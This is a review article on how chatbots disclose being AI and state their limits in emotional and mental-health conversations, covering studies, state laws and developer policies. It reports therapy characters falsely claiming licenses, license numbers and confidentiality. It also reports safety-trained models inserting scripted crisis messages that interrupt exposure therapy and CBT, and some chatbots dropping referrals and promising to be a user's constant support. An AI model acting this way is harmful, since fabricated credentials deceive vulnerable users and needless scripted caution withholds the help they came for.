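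Morris also said this advantage disappeared once people learned a machine had helped write the messages. "Simulated empathy feels weird, empty," he wrote. This fits the label experiments, but it is weak evidence because Morris had no official data to share, according to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023).

It is also unclear what people learned and when. Messages written with AI already carried the notice "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", so either recipients understood it and gave the high ratings knowing that AI was involved, or the notice failed as a label.

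Critics accused Koko of experimenting on vulnerable people without informed consent. Gizmodo Australia quotes Morris as replying that Koko had explained the bot when people signed up. He also argued that the test was exempt from the usual consent rules because people had opted in and Koko had kept them anonymous. But the notice didn't explain what Koko Bot was or mention an experiment, and recipients saw it only once the reply had arrived. Someone who had asked for help with depression could easily have missed that they were in a test.

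### When an AI label is reassuring

Believing support comes from an AI can also make people feel better. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, ran six studies with 3,341 US adults on support after minor upsets such as a rude remark. In simulated situations, people who believed the support came from an AI worried less about being judged than those who believed it came from a person, and they felt better as a result. It made no difference whether the person was a coworker or a stranger. The same happened when people discussed real upsets with an actual AI or human.

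People also began with low expectations of an AI's empathy. When its replies exceeded those expectations, they considered its support more effective.

Rubin and colleagues mostly measured something different, so their findings conflict with these results less than they seem to. A man whose boss has humiliated him might find an AI's sympathy hollow and still be relieved that no human has heard the story. Raveendhran and Foulk measured people's reactions immediately after minor upsets, so the relief may not last or extend to serious problems. Still, their explanation matches that of Gratch and colleagues, whose participants were less guarded when they believed their interviewer was a computer.

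### Could reminders do harm?

Supporters of reminders worry that users can forget during a long conversation that they are talking to an AI. Volpato and colleagues' diary study gives this worry some support, since the AI's personal and positive language seemed to make people less likely to remember it was a machine. Some laws already require reminders. An opinion article in Undark (2025) argues that one-time notices are not enough, and that chatbots in emotionally sensitive conversations should frequently remind users that they are talking to an AI system with clear limits.

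Linnea Laestadius, who led the 2022 study of dependence on Replika, disagrees. She and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminders are risky. Laestadius told The Independent that the evidence does not support the intuitive idea that people would become less attached if they remembered they were talking to a chatbot.

Campos-Castillo added that people confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or turn a whole school against them. Reminding them that they're talking to a machine might therefore encourage them to reveal more and become more attached. WUWM, a Milwaukee radio station, reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also point out that the law doesn't protect what people tell a chatbot as it does what they tell a doctor or lawyer.

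They also argue that reminders could hurt the people who depend most on a chatbot. Someone who turned to it out of loneliness may be distressed by repeated reminders that their companion isn't human. Campos-Castillo suggests that, in extreme cases, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports that a young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in a final message.

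That message shows that a user can have such a wish, but not that reminders cause it. The argument about confiding has more support. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) found that people tended to disclose more deeply to generative AI when they saw it as both very unlike a human and similar to themselves in how it thinks. This was only an association, and people who had confided a lot may have decided afterwards that the AI thought like them.

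Woebot's users quickly formed a bond with it even though it openly presented itself as a robot, which is a good reason to doubt that reminders prevent attachment. But none of them used a version that hid this, so we can't tell whether hiding it would have made the bond stronger.

Nobody seems to have published a randomized trial comparing repeated reminders with no reminders in emotional conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find the best wording and measure how reminders affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026). Without such studies, the benefits and harms of reminders are mostly conjecture.

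### General disclaimers

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small study by a high school student, showed 52 people short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. Their average trust was 3.94 out of 5, and moving a disclaimer or making it bold did not reliably change how much people said it had influenced them. Some participants took a warning about possible errors as a sign that the AI was honest and knew its limits, so they trusted it more. However, people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for those who saw one in bold, so such answers are a poor guide to what disclaimers do.

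It is better to watch what people do with the advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate how many beans were in a jar. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was good or bad. For some participants, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it, because the AI might not know their full situation.

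The disclaimer made people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice on the logic questions. But on the bean estimates, people gave the advice less weight and got no better at telling good advice from bad. Bo and colleagues also tried highlighting the most uncertain words in the model's output, and giving an argument without stating the answer. On the logic questions, both methods made people rely less on bad advice, but people also seemed to follow less of the good advice.

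The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behavior. That conclusion is a little too pessimistic, since the disclaimer did change behavior on both tasks. But each person answered only four questions, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night would see it hundreds of times.

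### "I'm not sure, but…"

A general disclaimer can't show users which advice to reject, because it is the same under every answer. A statement of doubt about a particular answer might do so, and *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people and eight yes-or-no medical questions.

Some participants got no AI help. The rest saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. For two of the groups that saw AI answers, half of the answers expressed doubt, either personally ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but…"). People could also follow the AI's links or search the internet. The table shows how often their final answers were correct.

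| Group | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without any doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with personal doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% |

Personal doubt reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Most of the improvement came from questions the AI got wrong, although people still did much worse on those questions than people without AI did. The effects of impersonal doubt were smaller and not statistically reliable.

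The researchers assigned the doubt at random, so it gave no clue about which answers were wrong. The doubt seems to have helped by making people check. People in the personal-doubt group reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others. They also did better than the group that saw no doubt when the AI stated a wrong answer confidently (44% correct, compared with 33%), so the doubt may have made them more careful in general.

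People who saw the system express personal doubt were also less willing to use it again. Companies that want to keep their users therefore have a reason to avoid such wording, even though it made users more accurate.

Small changes in wording can make a large difference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers beginning with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Numbers may work less well than words. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) adapted Kim and colleagues' task for 192 people and showed them the model's own uncertainty scores. Some saw one score for the whole answer, others saw one for each step of the reasoning, and others saw the least certain words highlighted.

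None of these displays made people more accurate or better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People who saw a score for each step checked less, clicking links for 32% of questions instead of 56%. They may have felt that the scores made checking unnecessary. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores failed to help partly because models are often too confident.

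### Doubt in the wrong place

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested whether hedges need to be accurate. For one group, the researchers added hedges only to wrong answers. For another, they based the hedges on the model's own uncertainty, and 69% of the hedged answers were wrong. The table shows how often people accepted the same kinds of answer with and without hedges.

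| Answers | Without hedging | With hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged by the researchers | 59% | 34% |
| Wrong, hedged by the model | 57% | 41% |
| Right, hedged by the model | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, missed by the model | 56% | 62% |

When the researchers placed the hedges, people accepted far fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones, so their trust better matched the answers' accuracy. When the model placed them, people also rejected many right answers. They may even have accepted more of the wrong answers that had no hedge, as if that meant the answers were right. The differences in the model's group were not statistically reliable, but they show how poorly placed hedges could mislead people.

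Models have not been good at expressing doubt where it is warranted. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research showing that models hedge too little because they favor decisive answers. In another study it cites, models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of how good the explanations were. Newer models may do better, but "better" is hard to define for emotional advice. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) excludes subjective advice from its tests, as most such work does, because there is no agreed answer to check the model's confidence against.

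### Which findings apply to emotional conversations?

| Message | Main effect | Tested in emotional conversations? |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Lowers warmth, but can ease fear of judgment | Yes, but not for reliance on advice |
| Repeated reminder | Unknown | No randomized test |
| General disclaimer | Lowers reliance on advice, and improved calibration on one of two tasks | No |
| Statement of doubt | Improves calibration if it falls on wrong answers | No |

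The findings on expressed doubt may be the hardest to apply to conversations about personal problems. Kim and colleagues' participants could look up a medical fact when the AI seemed unsure. A woman who reads "I'm not sure your sister meant to hurt you" can't look that up, though she could ask her sister. If she can't check, the doubt may make her discount the advice whether or not it is sound. It could also make the reply feel less supportive when she is upset, which the quiz experiments did not measure.

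The AI Security Institute's trial is probably the closest research has come to testing caution in personal advice. Telling the model to stress safety did not reliably change how often people followed its advice. However, the researchers did not test statements of doubt from the model, and participants received little bad advice to reject.

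## What do developers and laws require a chatbot to say about itself?

Several US states now make some chatbots disclose that they are AI, and some forbid them from claiming a health license. These laws address a real problem, because chatbots on Instagram, Character.AI and other sites have told users they had licenses as therapists or doctors. But a chatbot can follow nearly all the rules and still give bad advice in a confident tone. The laws mostly cover what a chatbot says it is, and leave developers to decide what it tells users about the limits of a particular answer.

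### License numbers from imaginary therapists

In April 2025 a reporter told a therapist character on Instagram that they were severely depressed and asked whether it was licensed. It replied that it was a licensed psychologist and that everything they discussed was "completely confidential", according to 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*. It then listed a doctorate, over 10 years of experience and a license number, which it offered to help the reporter look up. The chatbot had made all of this up. Over several weeks, most of the therapy characters the reporter pressed for credentials did the same. Other users had built some of them with Meta's AI Studio, a tool for making chatbots, and the reporter had built the rest.

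The false promise of confidentiality may matter as much as the false license. Someone who believed the promise might reveal things they would never knowingly share with Meta.

*Senators Demand Meta Answer For AI Chatbots Posing as Licensed Therapists*, from 404 Media, reports that four Democratic senators urged Meta in June 2025 to limit this "blatant deception". The same month, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission about therapy characters on Meta's platforms and Character.AI. By then, Meta had added a scripted reply saying that the character was not licensed, but 404 Media found that characters unrelated to therapy gave the same reply when a user mentioned a "licensed therapist". The script seems to respond to the phrase rather than the user's question, much as ELIZA responded to keywords.

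Pennsylvania took Character.AI to court. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He typed that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated, and Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid license number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

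Pennsylvania sued on May 1, 2026, under its Medical Practice Act, which forbids people without a license from presenting themselves as doctors. The state must persuade the court that a company is practicing medicine when a character on its site claims to be a psychiatrist, but it doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt. Governor Shapiro's administration called this the first such action announced by a US governor. It has also set up a 12-member task force and a form for reporting chatbots.

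White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, tested 10 popular companion and role-play chatbots for the news site Spotlight PA. Characters on five other sites, Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi, gave false Pennsylvania license numbers, including "12345". Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

### Fraud or fiction?

The companies argue that their characters are entertainment. Kindroid told White that a character set up as a doctor will produce a plausible license number just as it would invent a patient's history. White's test of Replika partly supports this argument. The character first said that it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a license number only after White told it that it was a doctor, and a user who types that instruction knows that they gave the character that role.

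The argument is much weaker for Emilie. The investigator hadn't created the character, and a depressed person who searches for "psychiatry" may be looking for help rather than a story. Character.AI displays prominent warnings that its characters' replies are fiction, but someone who asks whether Emilie is licensed in their state may well be checking whether to believe those warnings, and the character's answer contradicts them. The other sites put similar warnings in their terms of service, which people can easily skip.

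### What happened to "I'm not a doctor"?

General-purpose assistants seldom claim a license, but many also seldom mention that they lack one. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to models released from 2022 to 2025. They counted only explicit statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", so "see your doctor" did not count. The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

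Disclaimers declined even more steeply for the 100 questions about mental health. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its replies to these questions, and GPT-4 did so in 43.7%. Of the four models from 2025, only Gemini 2.0 Flash included any.

Sharma and colleagues also tested models on medical images and found that the more accurate ones gave fewer disclaimers. Developers may have felt that better models needed fewer warnings. But users who get more accurate answers may check them less often, which would leave them less prepared for a wrong one.

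A newer, larger count covers only mental health. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models descriptions of 19 people, most of whom had a condition such as depression or anorexia, and asked for recommendations. Each description had three versions, written as if by a clinician, a relative or the person described. Of the 35,055 replies, 11% included a disclaimer and 85% recommended a professional. The table gives results for some of the models when the person wrote about themselves.

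| Model | Replies with a disclaimer | Replies recommending a professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2% | 99% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 91% | 99% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4% | 100% |

About half of the 41 models gave disclaimers in fewer than 2% of their replies overall. Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across developers or model generations.

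The 0.97% and 11% figures come from studies that asked different questions, so the rise doesn't mean that disclaimers have come back. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was in both studies, gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its replies to the mental health questions in the first but only 12% of its replies to people describing themselves in the second. Results for images vary as much. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its replies about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found hardly any in its replies about chest X-rays by late 2024. A single percentage for "AI models" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the models were asked.

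Chatbots now recommend a professional far more often than they disclaim expertise, though the 85% figure for recommendations may be too high. Flathers and colleagues used software to count them, and people who checked a sample of the replies found recommendations in only 74%.

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) found an even higher rate with questions that patients had sent to online doctors. Four models tested in July 2025 recommended a professional in 97% of 908 replies. Yet a doctor and a psychologist had judged that online advice would be enough at first for about a third of the questions. The models used more urgent wording for more serious problems, which gave users some guidance, but a person who reads "see a doctor" under almost every answer can't easily tell when it matters. Only 15 of the 227 questions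 were psychiatric, so the figures may differ for emotional problems.

Models can also be cautious by leaving out information. Flathers and colleagues asked an open question about a person with binge-eating disorder. The models suggested lisdexamfetamine, the only drug with US approval for that condition, in 92% of their replies to clinicians but in 18% of those to patients. Leaving it out may be sensible, since a patient can't prescribe it. But a patient wouldn't learn from "I'm not a doctor" that a clinician would have received a fuller answer. The models also couldn't check who was a clinician, and anyone can copy the style of a medical chart.

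### What the state laws demand

The main state laws on chatbots and emotional support differ in what they demand and who enforces them:

| Law | In force | Main demand | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI | State fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
| Nevada AB 406 | July 2025 | Companies may not present AI as able to provide professional mental health care | State fines of up to $15,000 per violation |
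| Illinois HB 1806 | August 2025 | Companies may not offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | State fines of up to $10,000 per violation |
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | AI companions must remind all users that they are not human, and companies need a crisis protocol | State penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI if users could be misled, and companies need a crisis protocol | Lawsuits by people who suffer harm |
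| California AB 489 | January 2026 | AI may not imply that it has a health license | Health licensing boards |

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Because people use ChatGPT for much more than work, the definition could cover general-purpose assistants as well as apps such as Replika.

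For adults, the company must give notice only if a reasonable person would think they were talking to a human. Few people who open ChatGPT would think so. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must disclose that it is AI and, at least every three hours, remind the user of this and suggest a break. New York requires reminders for adults too, at the start of a conversation and then every three hours. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York acted first. Researchers disagree about whether such reminders help, and legislators passed both laws without waiting for a trial to test them.

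Utah requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is AI before someone first uses it, when they return after a week away, and whenever they ask.

SB 243 also bars a companion chatbot from operating unless the company has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Under the protocol, a user who expresses suicidal thoughts must receive a notice referring them to a crisis service. The company must publish the details of the protocol.

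The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1119* (2026), known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, amends SB 243 and adds further protections for children. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on September 10, 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the law sets time limits for minors and requires safety plans. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company must alert the child's parents. OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported the law.

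### Banning the title or the treatment

AB 489 would apply to a character like Emilie more directly than Pennsylvania's older law does. It covers misleading titles, letters after a name and phrases that imply clinical authority, according to Hooper Lundy's *California's AB 489 Signed into Law*. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists the California Medical Association and the union SEIU California as the bill's sponsors. Both represent people who might compete with health chatbots, but a false license is still misleading. A license shows patients that somebody has checked a person's training, and nobody has done this for a chatbot.

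Nevada also restricts how companies describe their products, while Illinois goes further and restricts the use of AI in therapy. Licensed therapists in Illinois may use AI for administrative work, but the AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. This is close to Weizenbaum's position in 1976 that people should not use computers as therapists.

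The Illinois law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so a company might keep much the same conversation and change what it calls the product. A general-purpose assistant that never claims to be therapy may face fewer restrictions than an app that psychologists designed and tested for depression. If the law drives people from the tested app to the untested assistant, they won't be any safer.

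Supporters of a ban can reply that people who have never had therapy can't judge whether a program is providing it properly, and that a company shouldn't sell treatment until someone has shown it is safe. That is a strong argument for testing therapy chatbots before sale, but a weaker one for a ban that applies however well a chatbot does in trials.

### When does a chatbot count as a medical device?

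The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a chatbot is a medical device mainly by what its maker intends it to do. A chatbot sold to treat depression is a medical device and may need the FDA's authorization, while one sold for relaxation or general wellness usually doesn't. In November 2025, the FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI device for mental health, and it asked a committee of outside advisers how it should assess them.

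Companies have a commercial reason to write "not a substitute for therapy" in their terms, because the disclaimer helps keep the product outside the FDA's rules. The disclaimer may also be true and useful to users, but they can't tell from it whether the company tested its chatbot and found limits or never tested it.

Britain's medicines regulator also looks at a product's intended purpose when it decides whether a digital mental health tool is a medical device. The European Union's AI Act has a separate disclosure rule. From August 2, 2026, companies must design conversational AI systems so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

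### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing how they want their models to behave, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Companies use such documents in training, so the documents can influence every reply, whereas a notice required by law may appear only at the top of the screen.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, lets businesses that build on Claude give it another name and personality, but they may not have it deny being an AI to someone who asks "directly and sincerely". The word "sincerely" allows for role-play. A user can set up a story in which Claude plays a human doctor and keep it going, but Claude should drop the pretense if the user really wants to know whether it is an AI. Claude has to judge sincerity from text alone, and a confused or frightened user may not ask the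 question clearly.

Under both documents, models should be honest about uncertainty. The Model Spec ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking would reward a model for expressing doubt about answers likely to be wrong, which helped people most in the experiments on hedging. But it is hard to apply to emotional advice, which often has no agreed right answer.

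The companies are more reserved about general disclaimers. The Model Spec calls for short ones on medical and legal subjects, and the constitution lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious model. Consistent with this, Flathers and colleagues found that when people wrote about themselves, the nine Claude models included disclaimers in at most 5% of replies but recommended a professional in 86% to 99%.

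Since October 2025, the Model Spec's section "Respect real-world ties" has discouraged replies that could isolate people or make them rely emotionally on the model. Anthropic's constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. It lets Claude give emotional support while helping the person find other sources of it. Users may also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk. This exception spares people a suggestion they have heard many times, but it depends on Claude noticing when the risk changes. If someone's life is at risk, Claude should always point them to emergency services, whatever a business has instructed.

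These documents describe how a company wants its model to behave, but the model may behave differently. They also don't bind anyone else, including small companies that build companion apps on downloadable models.

### Who checks?

False license claims are the easiest violation to test, because anyone can ask the chatbot for a license number and look it up. But much of the public evidence comes from reporters and one state investigator who each tried some characters by hand. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State, Character.AI users have created over 18 million characters, so manual checks will miss nearly all of them. The Medical Board of California planned to help create an enforcement code for AB 489 cases, which would at least make complaints easier to count.

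Crisis protocols are harder to assess. From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, along with their protocols. The number of referrals won't show how many suicidal users a chatbot missed, or whether anyone called the helpline. A company could raise the number by issuing referrals to people who don't need them. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts but doesn't name any.

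Independent audits could examine the conversations themselves. An April version of Adam's Law would have companies submit audits and the state's attorney general publish an annual report on them, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The committee expected this to cost the state a great deal every year.

Developers test their own models too. OpenAI publishes figures on how often its models meet its standards in difficult conversations, and in October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to its routine safety tests. But the company sets its own standards and writes its own tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

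### Where the rules conflict

The most serious conflict concerns confidentiality. Adam's Law requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. An alert could save a child's life. But people tend to reveal more when they believe nobody is watching, so a teenager who knows about the alerts may hide the thoughts that would trigger one. A chatbot that doesn't mention the alerts would get more honest answers, but by misleading the teenager about who might learn of them. Some teenagers may also be in distress partly because of the parent who receives the alert.

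A second conflict would arise if the FDA authorized a therapy chatbot. The company would have to state what the product treats so that doctors and patients could use it properly. In Nevada, the same statement might count as a claim that AI can provide professional mental health care. Illinois might prohibit the chatbot from treating people without a therapist, even if trials had shown that it worked.

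Reminders can also clash with role-play, but companies can solve this more easily. New York's law makes the company responsible for the reminder, so the app can show a notice beside the conversation while the character stays in its role. The user then sees conflicting messages about what they are talking to, as Character.AI's users did when Emilie claimed to be a doctor on a site that labels its characters as fiction. This is honest only if the character doesn't contradict the notice when a user sincerely asks which one is true.

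## How should a model describe its limits in an emotional conversation?

A model should state the limits that affect what the user is about to do, and keep helping with the rest. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Experiments show that flattery distorts people's judgment and that well-placed doubt helps them reject wrong answers, but no study seems to have tested whether a model's description of itself changes which emotional advice people follow. The right wording also depends on the model's purpose, which people disagree about.

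### Three views of the model's role

Weizenbaum held that people should not hand emotional care to computers, and Illinois has put a version of this into law by barring AI from conducting therapy. On this view, a model should decline to provide such care and direct the user to a person. The best evidence for this view is that models sometimes reply badly to signs of a crisis, as they did in Moore and colleagues' tests, and an upset user may not notice. Vecchione and colleagues blame companies' incentives more than the models' replies. They add that care requires clinical judgment, an accountable institution and the ability to challenge habits that keep someone distressed, though a user can feel rapport with a model that offers none of these.

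Many people won't seek the help a model refers them to. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 Americans who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. About a third had no professional or peer available at the time. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three said they were often or always likely to use one.

Anthropic and OpenAI broadly take a different view, that a model should offer ordinary support and be candid about what it is not. Anthropic wants Claude to respond with empathy and be honest about its limitations as an AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also explains why it avoids a fixed rule to recommend professional help whenever emotions come up. A model trained to follow such a rule even when it doesn't help the person might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the user.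 The document offers no experiment to support this hypothesis.

Users' accounts give this view some support. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, 79% of respondents were satisfied with the conversation, and a significant number then took a positive step such as contacting a peer. But the survey recruited people who had used AI and were well enough to write about it later. Being satisfied also doesn't mean they recovered, and the AI Security Institute's trial found no lasting benefit from personal advice.

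Developers of specialized systems argue that a model should treat people where trials have shown that it can. Therabot's developers call it the first fully AI-powered mental health treatment in slides published by the FDA. The company Limbic has gone further by putting a product, Unpacked, on the US market. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), an article by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, reports that Unpacked offers CBT by phone to Medicare patients with depression. It is part of a pilot in which the FDA lets companies supply some devices before authorization while they collect data. Licensed clinicians supervise every patient, and the product excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or an eating disorder.

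Limbic's main evidence is a study in which 227 volunteers had one session with either its system, an ordinary language model, or a human CBT therapist. Clinicians who didn't know which was which scored the transcripts. Limbic's system averaged 4.5 for competence, compared with 3.2 for ordinary models, and also scored higher than the therapists. But as Innolitics points out, the study measured the quality of single sessions, not whether patients got better.

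These views suit different products, so they conflict less than they seem to. A tested program can reasonably describe itself as treatment, but only for the people and the version in the trial, as the Tessa chatbot showed after it was altered. A general-purpose assistant has no such evidence. It should probably offer support with everyday troubles, because refusing would leave some people with nobody to talk to, and hand over decisions about diagnosis, medication and immediate danger. Someone who gives more weight to preventing rare deaths than to giving many people modest comfort could reasonably want it to decline more often.

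### When scripted caution interrupts therapy

Telling a frightened person that they are safe can work against some treatments. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on two kinds of therapy.

In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, the patient recounts a traumatic memory and stays with it long enough to learn that the distress is bearable. Grounding draws the patient's attention back to the room, which interrupts this process and helps them avoid the memory. The models responded to 250 moments from invented exposure sessions, and three other language models judged the replies.

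In one session, a patient reliving a car crash described facing oncoming traffic, unable to move. The reference reply only asked for a distress rating. Qwen 3.5 told the patient they were safe in the room and should take a slow breath. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did much the same and also mentioned emergency services and a crisis line. In 49 cases, Gemini mistook a memory for a current emergency. It told a patient recalling a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene.

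The second test used 146 CBT exercises in which the model had to challenge an unhelpful thought and suggest a more balanced one. The researchers then added distress to 29 ordinary exercises, for example by having a client mention thoughts of self-harm before complaining about housework.

| Model | Appropriateness in exposure sessions | Cases flagged for inserting crisis resources | CBT score | CBT score with added distress |
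|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.61 | 83 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.62 | 139 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.48 | 50 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, and the exposure scores cover the 175 moments that software classed as close to a crisis. Three of the models acknowledged the patient's distress in all of these moments, so a test of empathy alone would not have revealed the problem. In the CBT exercises, GPT-OSS-20B often left the exercise unfinished once distress appeared. Sonnet usually finished, but in 31% of cases at least one judge flagged an added safety message.

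The results support a narrower claim than the title makes. No patients took part, so the study can't show clinical harm. The researchers also didn't compare the models with versions that had no safety training, so they can't be sure that safety training caused the interruptions. No clinician checked the scores, and the judges disagreed widely. One gave the exposure replies an average of 0.90 for appropriateness, and another 0.52.

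The most dramatic result is that appropriateness fell to between 0.22 and 0.33 for three models at the highest level of risk. It is also the weakest result, because that level had only six scenarios and the paper gives two different scores for Sonnet, 0.72 and 0.33. Suhas and colleagues also say that the models ranked the same in both therapies, but their own scores contradict this. Sonnet did best in the exposure sessions but scored lower in CBT, where Qwen's and Gemini's scores barely changed.

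Sonnet also may not have been wrong to check on a client who had just mentioned self-harm, since many therapists would want to ask about it before returning to the housework. Someone who types out a traumatic memory alone at night is not in exposure therapy, so grounding might help them. The exposure results are still good evidence that a stock safety message can show a failure to understand the situation. If a model can't tell whether a crash is happening now or is a memory, it can ask the user.

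### When a referral feels like rejection

Users describe similar interruptions in ordinary conversations. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 users and mental health professionals about chatbots' refusals and interviewed 16 of them. One man was chatting about how a single drink now made him tired when the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt "infantilized" because he obviously knew doctors existed. The reply also made him wonder what the system might do with what he had told it.

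Suggestions to take a walk outside upset a woman with a disability. She also avoided the 988 crisis line because she feared a loss of privacy and a visit from the police. One professional warned that a hopeless person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls this kind of harm "abrupt refusal secondary harm".

But a referral can be right even when it upsets the user. Another man was furious when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had done the right thing. The professionals generally supported referrals. Tang and colleagues took most of their survey scenarios from complaints in the news and on Reddit, and only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves, so the study can't show how often referrals do more harm than good.

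A model also has to decide what to do when the user declines outside help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. In each one, the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, received a recommendation to seek outside help, and then turned it down up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten.

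Neither giving up early nor persisting looks good. The chatbots that stopped urging the user to get help soonest were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere", a promise no model can keep, though it also asked about the user's safety. The most persistent chatbots mostly repeated themselves. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 2% asked what was stopping them. The scripted user never explained, so we can't tell from the study how a real person would have answered, but an answer would at least have given the model more information to respond to.

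On average, the chatbots acknowledged their own limits in about 36% of their replies after a refusal. The newer version did so less often than the older one in four of the five pairs.

### Seven lessons and their support

The evidence on trust suggests seven lessons for how a model should talk about itself. Only one of them has direct experimental support.

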